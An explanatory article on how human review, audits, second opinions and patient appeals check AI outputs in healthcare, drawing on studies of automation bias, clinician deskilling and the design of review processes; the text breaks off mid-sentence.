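# Human Review and Patient Appeal of AI Recommendations in Healthcare

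## What human review and patient appeal mean in healthcare AI

Human review means that a person examines what an AI system has produced about a patient and can accept, change or reject it. Patient appeal means that the patient, or someone acting for them, challenges a decision afterwards and gets someone to reconsider it. Both practices are older than AI. Radiologists have long re-read each other's films, and patients have long sought second opinions and disputed insurers' refusals to pay. AI has changed where both practices begin. A radiologist may now open a scan with a computer's finding already beside it, and a patient may be disputing a refusal that began as a program's score.

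### Four kinds of output

Most of the AI outputs that people review or dispute fall into four kinds. The simplest is a reading of a scan, such as when software analyses a chest X-ray and labels it "normal" or draws a box around a possible nodule. Another is a diagnosis or treatment suggestion, which usually draws on more than an image. A program might use a patient's symptoms, blood results and history to suggest pneumonia as the likely diagnosis and name an antibiotic.

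An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the medical note. After a ten-minute conversation about a sore knee, for example, it gives the doctor a half-page summary. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also lists transcripts, referral letters and clinical codes as possible outputs.

AI also makes recommendations about insurance coverage. For example, a surgeon asks an insurer to approve a back operation in advance, a step known as prior authorization. Software compares the request with the insurer's rules and recommends refusal. If the insurer refuses, its decision is called a coverage denial.

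The term "AI recommendation" covers outputs that propose something about a particular patient, such as a scan reading, a treatment suggestion or a coverage recommendation. It does not cover a drafted note that only records what people said, but the distinction is not strict, because some AI scribes also suggest tasks such as a referral. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* draws a similar regulatory line between some products that only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician to review, which fall outside medical device rules, and products meant to support diagnosis or treatment, which fall inside them.

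### Advising, sorting and acting

The same AI reading of a scan can carry very different amounts of authority, depending on what happens next. If advisory software reports "probable pneumonia", for example, a doctor still decides whether to prescribe treatment.

Triage software changes which patients get attention first. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification* describes it as a program that picks out urgent scans for review and gives no other information from its analysis. Under the matching regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the program does not mark any spot on the image or remove any case from the reading queue. A radiologist still reads every scan but sees a suspected brain bleed sooner. A bleed that the software misses keeps its place in the queue or moves back slightly as other cases move ahead of it.

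*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, describes programs in which triage determines how many people, "if any", will read an examination. When no one will read it, the software is acting on its own rather than sorting examinations for human review.

For software that acts, the most careful vocabulary comes from American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set that American doctors use to describe their services. The panel in charge of it accepted a revision in May 2026. "Assistive" software supplies clinically relevant data without a score or a conclusion. "Augmentative" software produces a score, index or classification that helps in managing the patient, but no independent interpretation. "Autonomous" software interprets as well, with no clinician involved while it does so, and it comes in three levels:

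- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or an action, and a clinician must implement or reject it.
- **Level II:** an action is on its way, and a clinician has a reasonable opportunity to cancel it beforehand, for instance after an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a clinician intervenes.

The label "autonomous" can mislead, since it includes Level I software, which in the ordinary sense only advises. A more practical test is what happens if the clinician is busy and does nothing. At Level I the recommendation is not carried out, while at Levels II and III the patient's care changes anyway. Doing nothing is not always safe, though, because a wrong "normal" result causes harm when nobody acts.

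### One case from start to finish

Anna, an invented patient, is 61 and sees her family doctor about a cough that has lasted two months. He sends her for a chest X-ray. The image shows a small shadow behind her heart, but the software that reads it labels the image normal.

The *input data* are the film, Anna's identity and the doctor's request. A radiographer can stop an error here by noticing a blurred film or the wrong name on the file. The doctor can help by writing on the request that Anna used to smoke. Later checks are poor at compensating for a film of the wrong patient.

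The *AI output* is the word "normal". Nobody intervenes while the program runs, so people have to prevent errors at this point in advance. Developers choose the confidence level the program must reach before it labels a film normal, and the hospital tests it on its own patients' films before relying on it. They can also set the software to send unusual cases to a specialist, which pathologists asked for in workshops described in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023).

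The *reviewer* is a radiologist, who has the film and the training to read it, so she is the person most likely to catch the shadow. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) says a proper check covers the inputs, the software's intended use, what the output means, the evidence behind it, what it leaves out, and whether it fits the patient's history and examination. Anna's radiologist might ask, for example, whether the program can detect shadows behind the heart. A clinician's presence doesn't guarantee such a check. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) argues that meaningful involvement requires enough information and opportunity to understand the output, to step in, and to alter, suspend or reverse its consequences. A radiologist with twenty seconds per film can do little meaningful review. Suppose that Anna's radiologist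 agrees with the label.

The family doctor makes the *decision*. He reads the report and chooses between ordering a CT scan and sending Anna home. He can stop the error without seeing the X-ray himself, because he knows that her cough is getting worse and that a clear X-ray doesn't explain it, but he decides to wait.

The *record* now includes the radiology report and the visit note, which an ambient scribe drafted. The draft has "no weight loss" where Anna said "some weight loss". The doctor can still correct this error. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the person who uses a scribe responsible for checking its notes every time and correcting mistakes before anything enters the record. If he skims the note and saves it, the next doctor who opens the file will find a normal film and no weight loss, and each error will make the other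 look more believable.

With *notice to the patient*, Anna learns that her X-ray was clear and reads the note online. She can't judge the film, but she knows what she said in the consultation, so she can easily spot the scribe's error if she is allowed to see the note. How much else patients should be told is less settled. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* describes the doctor as a mediator who turns the system's explanation into something the patient can follow, but treats whether to disclose every use of AI as a harder question. For scribes, NHS England advises clinicians to tell patients at the start of the session that one is being used.

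Anna makes the *challenge* by sending an amendment request, a formal request to correct or complete her record, and asking for somebody else to look at the X-ray. Whoever handles her message at the practice can pass it on or lose it. Her earlier agreement to the use of AI does not help her now. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* states that "consent is not contestability", where contestability means the practical ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. Her legal rights to make such a challenge vary by country.

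Another radiologist does the *reconsideration*, and she can stop the error only if she gets the film and not just the earlier report. She may agree with her colleague. In discussing European data protection law, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* distinguishes between asking for a human to step in and asking for a different outcome. If the hospital also wants to find out how the label came about, it needs the data that went into it, recorded while the system was running. The Council of Europe calls this traceability.

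This time the radiologist sees the shadow, but her colleague was not necessarily at fault for missing it. In workshops held by Redrup Hill and colleagues, pathologists distinguished a discrepancy, which is a difference of professional opinion, from an error, which is a failure to meet the expected standard. Missing a faint shadow behind the heart could be either.

*Correction* involves several steps. The radiologist issues a new report, and the family doctor orders the CT scan, tells Anna why and amends the note. NHS England also wants organisations to correct any other record that has taken in the wrong information. If they keep the recording or transcript for longer, they need not rewrite it, but their records must show that its content is inaccurate. The staff who do this work are the last people able to stop the error, since one hospital letter containing "no weight loss" can lead to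 the same mistake again.

If an insurer had to approve Anna's CT scan, a parallel chain would begin with the doctor's request as the input data and include a payment decision near the end. The clinician who reviews the request for the insurer could stop a mistaken refusal. Anna or the family doctor could also stop it by disputing it.

### Four checks that people often confuse

Anna's case contains a review before the decision and something close to a second opinion after it. Routine audits and appeals are different again.

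| | Who starts it | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before a decision takes effect | The hospital or insurer, as a fixed step in its routine | One patient's data and the AI output | That patient's result, before anyone acts on it |
| Routine audit | The hospital, the payer or an oversight body | A batch or sample of finished cases | How the service runs; one patient's result only if the audit leads to a recall |
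| Second opinion | The patient, a relative with the patient's consent, or the treating clinician | Records and earlier test results, and usually the patient | Nothing directly: it adds another diagnosis or plan |
| Appeal | The person affected, or someone acting for them | The decision, the reasons for it and any new evidence | The decision itself, in whole or in part |

In both an audit and a review, a professional goes over work already done, but the two serve different purposes. According to NHS England's *Clinical audits and registries*, a clinical audit determines whether care meets standards and where a service needs to improve. An audit that found Anna's film six months later would mostly help other patients. Audits also need something to compare. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that once radiologists stop reporting the films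 that software classifies as normal, the hospital loses its usual audits of discrepancies, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of those films. Relying on staff to report incidents probably won't be enough, because people rarely report incidents involving medical devices.

A second opinion is a fresh assessment by another clinician. Healthwatch's *Getting a second opinion about your care* (2025) describes it as the patient's choice after a diagnosis or treatment plan, though a consultant may also ask a colleague about a complicated case. NHS 111 Wales' *Second opinion* adds that the new consultant receives the relevant test results and X-rays but does not automatically take over the patient's care, so the patient may still have to arrange treatment with one of the two consultants. If the new consultant also receives an earlier report containing an AI finding, the second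 opinion may be less independent than the patient supposes.

An appeal, unlike a second opinion, ends in a ruling on the decision. In American health insurance, a patient can ask the insurer to reconsider its denial (an internal appeal) and can then ask an independent body to review it. According to the US government's glossary entry *External review*, the independent reviewer either upholds the plan's decision or overturns all or some of it.

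Three of the four are present in WISeR, a trial programme in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In WISeR, outside companies use AI and other software to help assess prior authorization requests. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every request that a company intends to refuse, before the decision is made. CMS regularly audits whether the companies' determinations match Medicare's coverage criteria, and patients and providers keep their ordinary rights of appeal. Providers can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician, but these are further attempts at the original request, not appeals. The scheme does not provide second opinions. Its reviewers assess whether a request meets the criteria for payment, and a patient who wonders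 whether the diagnosis is right has to go elsewhere.

### Sensitivity, specificity and automation bias

*Sensitivity* and *specificity* measure how often a scan reading is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the reading correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reading correctly clears.

Suppose software reads X-rays from 100 people, 10 of whom have a tumour. It flags 8 of the 10, so its sensitivity is 80%. It clears 81 of the 90 people without a tumour and wrongly flags the other 9, so its specificity is 90%. Only 8 of its 17 flags are therefore correct, and that share falls as the disease gets rarer. With 10 tumours among 1,000 people, the same software would raise 8 correct flags and 99 false alarms. Developers can make it flag more readily, which raises sensitivity but generally lowers specificity.

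*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. The Council of Europe describes clinicians who trust a system because it seems objective, accurate or complex, even though nobody has proved that it works. In the example of the 100 X-rays, a radiologist might spot both of the tumours that the software missed if she read the images unaided, but only one if she saw the word "normal" on the screen. Automation bias would then have caused her to miss the other. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct output, which is called a *false override*. The radiologist would make one if she dismissed one of the software's 8 correct flags.

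She also clears 6 of the 9 false alarms, which raises specificity from 90% to about 97% and spares six healthy people further tests. But she still finds only 8 of the 10 tumours, the same number as the software alone, because she catches one it missed and dismisses one it had correctly flagged. The patient whose tumour she dismisses is sent home without treatment, while the one whose tumour she catches gets treated.

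## Why AI outputs need checking and why reviewers miss errors

Human review helps patients only if AI systems make errors and reviewers notice them. There is good evidence that AI systems make errors, but much weaker evidence that reviewers catch them. In some experiments, doctors who saw a wrong AI answer did worse than doctors who saw no AI answer.

### What a reviewer might catch

Some errors begin before the software runs. A program that receives a blurred film, or another patient's blood results, may return an answer that looks as confident as any other. Missing information can also cause errors. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes a system for diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans in which radiologists can confirm, change or reject the software's result, partly because they have information about the patient that the algorithm lacks. Similarly,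 a family doctor who knows that a patient's husband has just died will interpret her weight loss differently from a program given only her weight measurements.

Other errors come from the model's training data. A model learns from past patients and may do worse on people who differ from them. Participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a qualitative study, said that models in those countries often rely on data from richer ones. They said the models' predictions risk being biased or clinically irrelevant unless local experts review them. One participant described a model with accuracy scores of 99% but little practical use.

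Models in routine hospital use can fail too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning, includes an independent test of a sepsis model already in clinical use. The model scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would give the first a higher risk score only about 63% of the time. According to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed the model's decline. Such a decline is hard to notice because a doctor sees one patient at a time and a single missed case looks like bad luck.

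Large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, can also invent content. NEJM Clinician warns that they produce plausible-sounding errors. A summary of a patient's history might include a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned, worded just like the true items. A reviewer can catch this by checking the original notes, but not from the summary alone.

A program can also do harm by accurately predicting the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm built by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. mlib's *The doctor's blind spot* recounts that American hospitals and insurers used it to pick out patients with complex health needs for additional care, and that it affected decisions about more than 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users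 treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores and had to be sicker to qualify for the same help.

A clinician who reviewed those scores one by one would have had little chance of noticing the pattern, because a middling score for one patient doesn't look wrong. Finding it requires an audit that compares how ill Black and white patients with the same score are. The sepsis model's flaws were also hard to see case by case and needed an audit. Case-by-case review is much better suited to errors like the wrong film, the missing fact and the invented allergy.

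### Which reasons would survive a more accurate AI

People also give moral reasons for keeping a person involved. In the focus groups behind *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, some participants thought AI might outperform human judgment in certain situations, such as by spotting early signs that a treatment is failing, but still wanted it to remain a support tool. The study stresses that the clinician remains accountable even when clinical judgment is unreliable. *News and views*, a commentary, argues that clinicians cannot leave it to an algorithm to discuss uncertain outcomes or gain consent. Patients have their own reasons. One person with Parkinson's disease, in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, found it good to know "that someone is supervising the decision".

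If AI became clearly more accurate than clinicians at reading scans and suggesting diagnoses, invented content would be less of a worry, because a system that often made things up could hardly be so accurate. Unfamiliar patients would also be less of a worry, provided that someone had measured the system's accuracy on those patients and not just on average. The other practical reasons for checking would be less affected. Even a perfect reading is wrong for the patient if the scan belongs to someone else, and a system can't weigh facts that nobody gave it. Greater accuracy would not have helped with Optum's algorithm, because a version that predicted costs more precisely would have underserved the same patients.

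The moral reasons for human review would also still apply if AI became more accurate, but they support something narrower than checking every output. Whether a few more months of life are worth a harsh course of chemotherapy depends on what the patient values, so somebody has to talk to her about it, but a radiologist doesn't have to re-read her scan for that. Accountability requires someone who can answer for the result, but this could be the hospital that chose the software and monitors it. Reassurance depends on what patients find reassuring, which may or may not change as they get used to AI. The case for having a person talk with patients would therefore be stronger than the case for having one check every reading.

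### What doctors do with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what was supposedly an AI system. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, reports that readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. The review also cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

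Experience sometimes protects readers better than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, where there were none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The last result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because each group had so few readers.

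Qazi and colleagues tested whether training could substitute for experience in a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. The researchers gave 22 physicians access to error-free recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other 22. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

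Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice was partly wrong. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. On choosing the most likely diagnosis alone, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages probably understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three vignettes with sound advice, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the other three. The averages also include participants who didn't look at the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

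One could object that the trial shows the effect of bad information and not automation bias as such. A mistaken opinion from a colleague may also worsen a doctor's diagnosis. To separate the two effects, the trial would need a control group that received the same flawed text under the name of a human specialist. If that group did just as badly, the problem would be bad information in general. If it did better, the physicians must have scrutinized ChatGPT's advice less closely than they would a specialist's. A group given no advice would show how much of the 14 points came from being misled and how much from missing the good advice that the other group had.

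The objection is fair, and Sánchez likewise treats results from trials without the necessary comparison group as signals to follow up, not as demonstrated effects. But the result is worrying either way for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch AI errors. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. Warnings about AI make sense if doctors trust machines too readily, but if the problem is bad information, doctors need something independent to check it against, such as the original notes or a colleague who hasn't seen the advice.

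An older study did include answers given without AI. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to identify the cause of acute respiratory failure in vignettes about hospital patients. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in any patient over a certain age, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The biased advice therefore led them to get some cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

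Jabbour and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations would protect clinicians from a model's errors. Some participants also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had supposedly relied on, which should have helped them see that its reasoning was poor. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference of about two points from participants who saw no explanation could easily be chance.

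A written explanation gives an expert something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Digital Health Insights reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a written explanation from a language model or pictures of similar conditions. The results suggested that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good, particularly when authoritative-sounding text persuades people who can't judge it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when a language model's explanation came first.

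Even diligent doctors can miss errors. Sánchez points out that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training people to avoid biases has had inconsistent results. A doctor who has never seen a case of a rare disease may not be able to tell that the software has wrongly suggested it, even if she thinks hard about it.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

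If doctors can't reliably tell which advice is wrong, on-screen cues might help them decide what to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted as a preprint in June 2026. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in the advice for three. The control group saw only the advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

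The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings probably helped, but the true benefit could be anything from trivial to about as large as the harm in the first trial. The gain is in a composite score, not in the share of correct diagnoses. According to the copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2026), participants earn 18 points per vignette for the most accurate final diagnosis or 9 for a reasonable one, and single points for plausible alternatives, supporting and opposing findings, and good next steps.

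According to the registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the system averages the ratings. One of the three is therefore the same model that gave the advice. The light is red if the average falls below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, green if it is 100%, and orange in between.

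Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 40 average 75, so the light turns red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 45 average nearly 82, so the light is orange, even though one model gave a very low rating. Averaging protects against one badly calibrated model, but it can also hide a low rating from the only model that detected the error.

The more serious weakness is that the three models may make the same mistakes. They have probably learned from much of the same medical text, and if the case description leaves out the patient's weight loss, all three will rate the advice without it. The trial could not test this properly, because people had written the errors into ChatGPT's advice. On a ward, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and it may well rate them as correct. An orange or green light indicating confidence in a wrong diagnosis could then leave the doctor less suspicious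 than no light would.

The colours could cause trouble even when the models perform well. Green requires all three models to be completely certain, so much sound advice will probably be orange, and doctors may learn to ignore a colour they see all day. Too many red lights on correct advice would lead doctors to override it wrongly. The trial also cannot show which part of the warning worked, since everyone in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the lights.

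### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer can only catch the software's mistakes if she could have done the task without it. That ability may fade with disuse. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a system. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

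A six-point drop would matter for patients, but the study's design can't show that AI caused it. The study compared different patients at different times, with no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same months. If the later patients were healthier or the clinics were busier, detection could have fallen anyway.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

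| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found that these doctors' detection afterwards was about the same as at the start, so they had neither learned from the software nor lost skill by using it. The experienced doctors' detection hardly changed at any point.

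This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, again without a comparison group, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval also allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is not far from the Polish drop. The two studies also counted different polyps. The Norwegian study excluded those under 5 millimetres, and a doctor who had grown used to the software's help might miss the smallest ones first. For now, loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but the evidence from the two studies conflicts.

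### Whether review is only symbolic

According to a BMJ (2026) article, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II's argument that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely.

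In a June 2026 *Lancet* Viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues go further, arguing that human oversight works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no individual doctor could. Some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a system designed around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will tend to miss them. Clinicians also work under constraints that stop them from questioning the software properly. In many poorer countries, where one doctor may look after an enormous number of patients, they consider constant human oversight unrealistic and possibly riskier.

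The Viewpoint uses social theory to make its argument and does not measure how often review fails. Optum's algorithm fits its first reason well, since checking individual scores, however carefully, would not have exposed the problem. The experiments partly support the Viewpoint's third reason. But physicians in the first Qazi trial had more than twelve minutes per vignette, longer than many working doctors get, and wrong advice still lowered their scores, so time pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* argues that hospitals should not use review time as a sign of quality, because a reviewer can spend a long time and still rubber-stamp the output, while an effective review may be very short.

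However, "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. Very experienced readers in the mammography experiment judged 45.5% of cases correctly when the advice was wrong, and those in the aneurysm study ignored all the false marks. A check that stops nearly half of the errors is a poor safeguard, but it protects some patients.

The Viewpoint proposes treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and shifting legal responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that build and use the software. Treating AI as one voice still depends on clinicians who are willing to disagree with it. Duke Health AI Governance's *Comment* lists what clinicians would need to do this, including time to assess outputs and the authority to challenge them.

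### AI alone against clinicians using AI

The Viewpoint argues that reviewers do too little. Another objection is that they sometimes make good outputs worse. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says that on some complex reasoning tasks, AI systems alone do better than people who have access to the same systems. It says these recent results contradict a long-held assumption in medical informatics that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone.

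Much of this debate started with a result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The study gave vignettes to doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine, some of whom could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Sánchez reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it could have given the doctors much better answers, but they gained almost nothing from using it.

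This is roughly the opposite of automation bias, and both failures can affect the same review. Suppose that an AI system is right about 90 patients in 100. A reviewer catches 4 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects 5 of the 90 correct answers. After her review, 89 patients have the right answer, one fewer than before. In general, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, and this gets harder as the AI improves. If the system were right about 98 patients, catching 40% of its errors would save less than one patient per hundred on average, so even one false override would cancel the benefit. (The sums treat all errors as equally serious. A reviewer who mostly prevents deaths and mostly causes extra tests is still worth having.)

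Relying on doctors without AI is not very safe either. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of American adults who receive outpatient care, or around 12 million people a year.

There are good reasons not to remove doctors yet. Sánchez's review, which excluded preprints, found only one eligible randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, the one by Goh and colleagues. The BMJ article notes that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced AI system, so practice might close some of the gap. The first Qazi trial makes this slightly less likely, since 20 hours of training did not stop wrong advice from doing damage.

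The vignettes are a bigger problem. Somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the relevant facts. A vignette can't contain another patient's blood results by accident, and it rarely omits the detail that matters most. So these tests exclude the errors that most justify human review. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models may well score higher on vignettes, but that wouldn't show how well they handle a confused patient and an incomplete file.

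Results are clearer in narrower tasks, though they don't all favour the same arrangement. In a randomized trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when AI software marked areas for them to examine and in 40.4% without it. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, an autonomous system examined 900 people with diabetes without a specialist checking its readings at the point of care. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the targets agreed in advance for the US regulator. That supports letting the software work alone on this one task, but the trial did not test whether a specialist's review would have improved or worsened the results.

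## How a second review is designed

A hospital that wants people to check AI outputs has to decide which outputs they check, what they see beforehand, how long they get, and who makes the final decision. Each choice affects how many AI errors reach patients and how many correct outputs reviewers wrongly change. The simple calculations that follow show these trade-offs. Their numbers are illustrative unless they come from a study or an official document.

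Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. One reviewer checks them all, catches 70% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. She removes 350 of the 500 errors, leaving 150, but adds 190 new ones by overriding correct outputs. After her review 340 results are wrong, and she introduced more than half of them. At three minutes per output, she spends 500 hours to reduce the number of wrong results by 160, or about three hours for each.

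Correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones, so small changes in the false override rate have a large effect on the number of errors. If the reviewer wrongly overrode 3.7% of correct outputs, she would create about as many errors as she removed. A hospital that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would miss the new errors they introduced.

### Which outputs to review

Reviewing only low-confidence outputs can be more accurate than reviewing everything, although reviewing everything is the easiest rule to explain. Suppose the software marks 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs as low-confidence, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. Reviewing only those takes 100 hours. The reviewer catches 210 errors and overrides 34 correct outputs, which leaves 324 wrong results among the 10,000. That is slightly fewer than if she had reviewed them all, for a fifth of the work, because in the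 other 8,000 she would have caught 140 errors and created 156.

Reviewing only low-confidence outputs works only if the software's confidence scores track its accuracy. If the 2,000 low-confidence outputs contained just 100 errors, no more than a random selection would, 468 wrong results would remain. Even a good confidence score leaves 200 errors unreviewed, including some that people are best placed to catch, such as a high-confidence reading of the wrong patient's film.

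A hospital can instead choose which outputs to review by how much harm an error would do. It might review every renewal of a blood thinner and few renewals of a hay fever tablet, even if the AI is equally accurate on both. Somebody has to rank the risks in advance, though, and a drug that is safe for most people may be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys.

Random sampling protects very few patients directly. A 5% sample of the 10,000 outputs would contain about 25 errors, and the reviewer would catch 17 or 18 of them. Sampling is useful because it shows what is going wrong among outputs that looked safe, but it is much worse at finding rare, serious errors. If one output in 1,000 is seriously wrong, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 500 contains no such error. It is probably most sensible to review all the high-risk and low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest.

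Selective review also changes the reviewers' work. Participants in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops expected AI to leave pathologists with the hardest cases. They wondered how junior pathologists would then learn, since juniors build expertise by examining whole slides, not just flagged areas. Reviewing a random sample could help a little by giving juniors some ordinary cases to read. But one participant argued that people "should not always stay in the loop" when a health system is over capacity.

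### Who judges first

A reviewer who sees the AI output first can work faster but is more exposed to automation bias. If she records her own judgment first, she can compare the output with it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors did better seeing an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. The trial used 70 doctors, a set of written cases to diagnose, and a customised version of GPT-4 that then summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, compared with 82% for those who answered first and 75% with conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for patients, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points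 higher, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16.

This is limited evidence for showing the AI output first, because the model alone scored about as well as the doctors did with its help. Doctors could have raised their average score by following advice that was usually right. Review is worthwhile only if it helps when the advice is wrong, and the trial used the model's ordinary answers, without planted errors. Even so, among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI and rose in 36%.

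The trial also found that the AI's answers depended on whether it went before or after the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it went first and 48% of the time when it went second, after receiving the doctor's answer. Much of its apparent agreement therefore probably came from repeating the doctor's answer and was not independent confirmation.

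A hospital can avoid both problems by having the software analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until she has recorded her view. The main drawback is that this may take longer. In the trial, doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, which would add up to nearly 160 hours over 10,000 cases, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

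If one reviewer misses 30% of errors, it is tempting to think that two will miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. That is true only if their misses are unrelated. In general,

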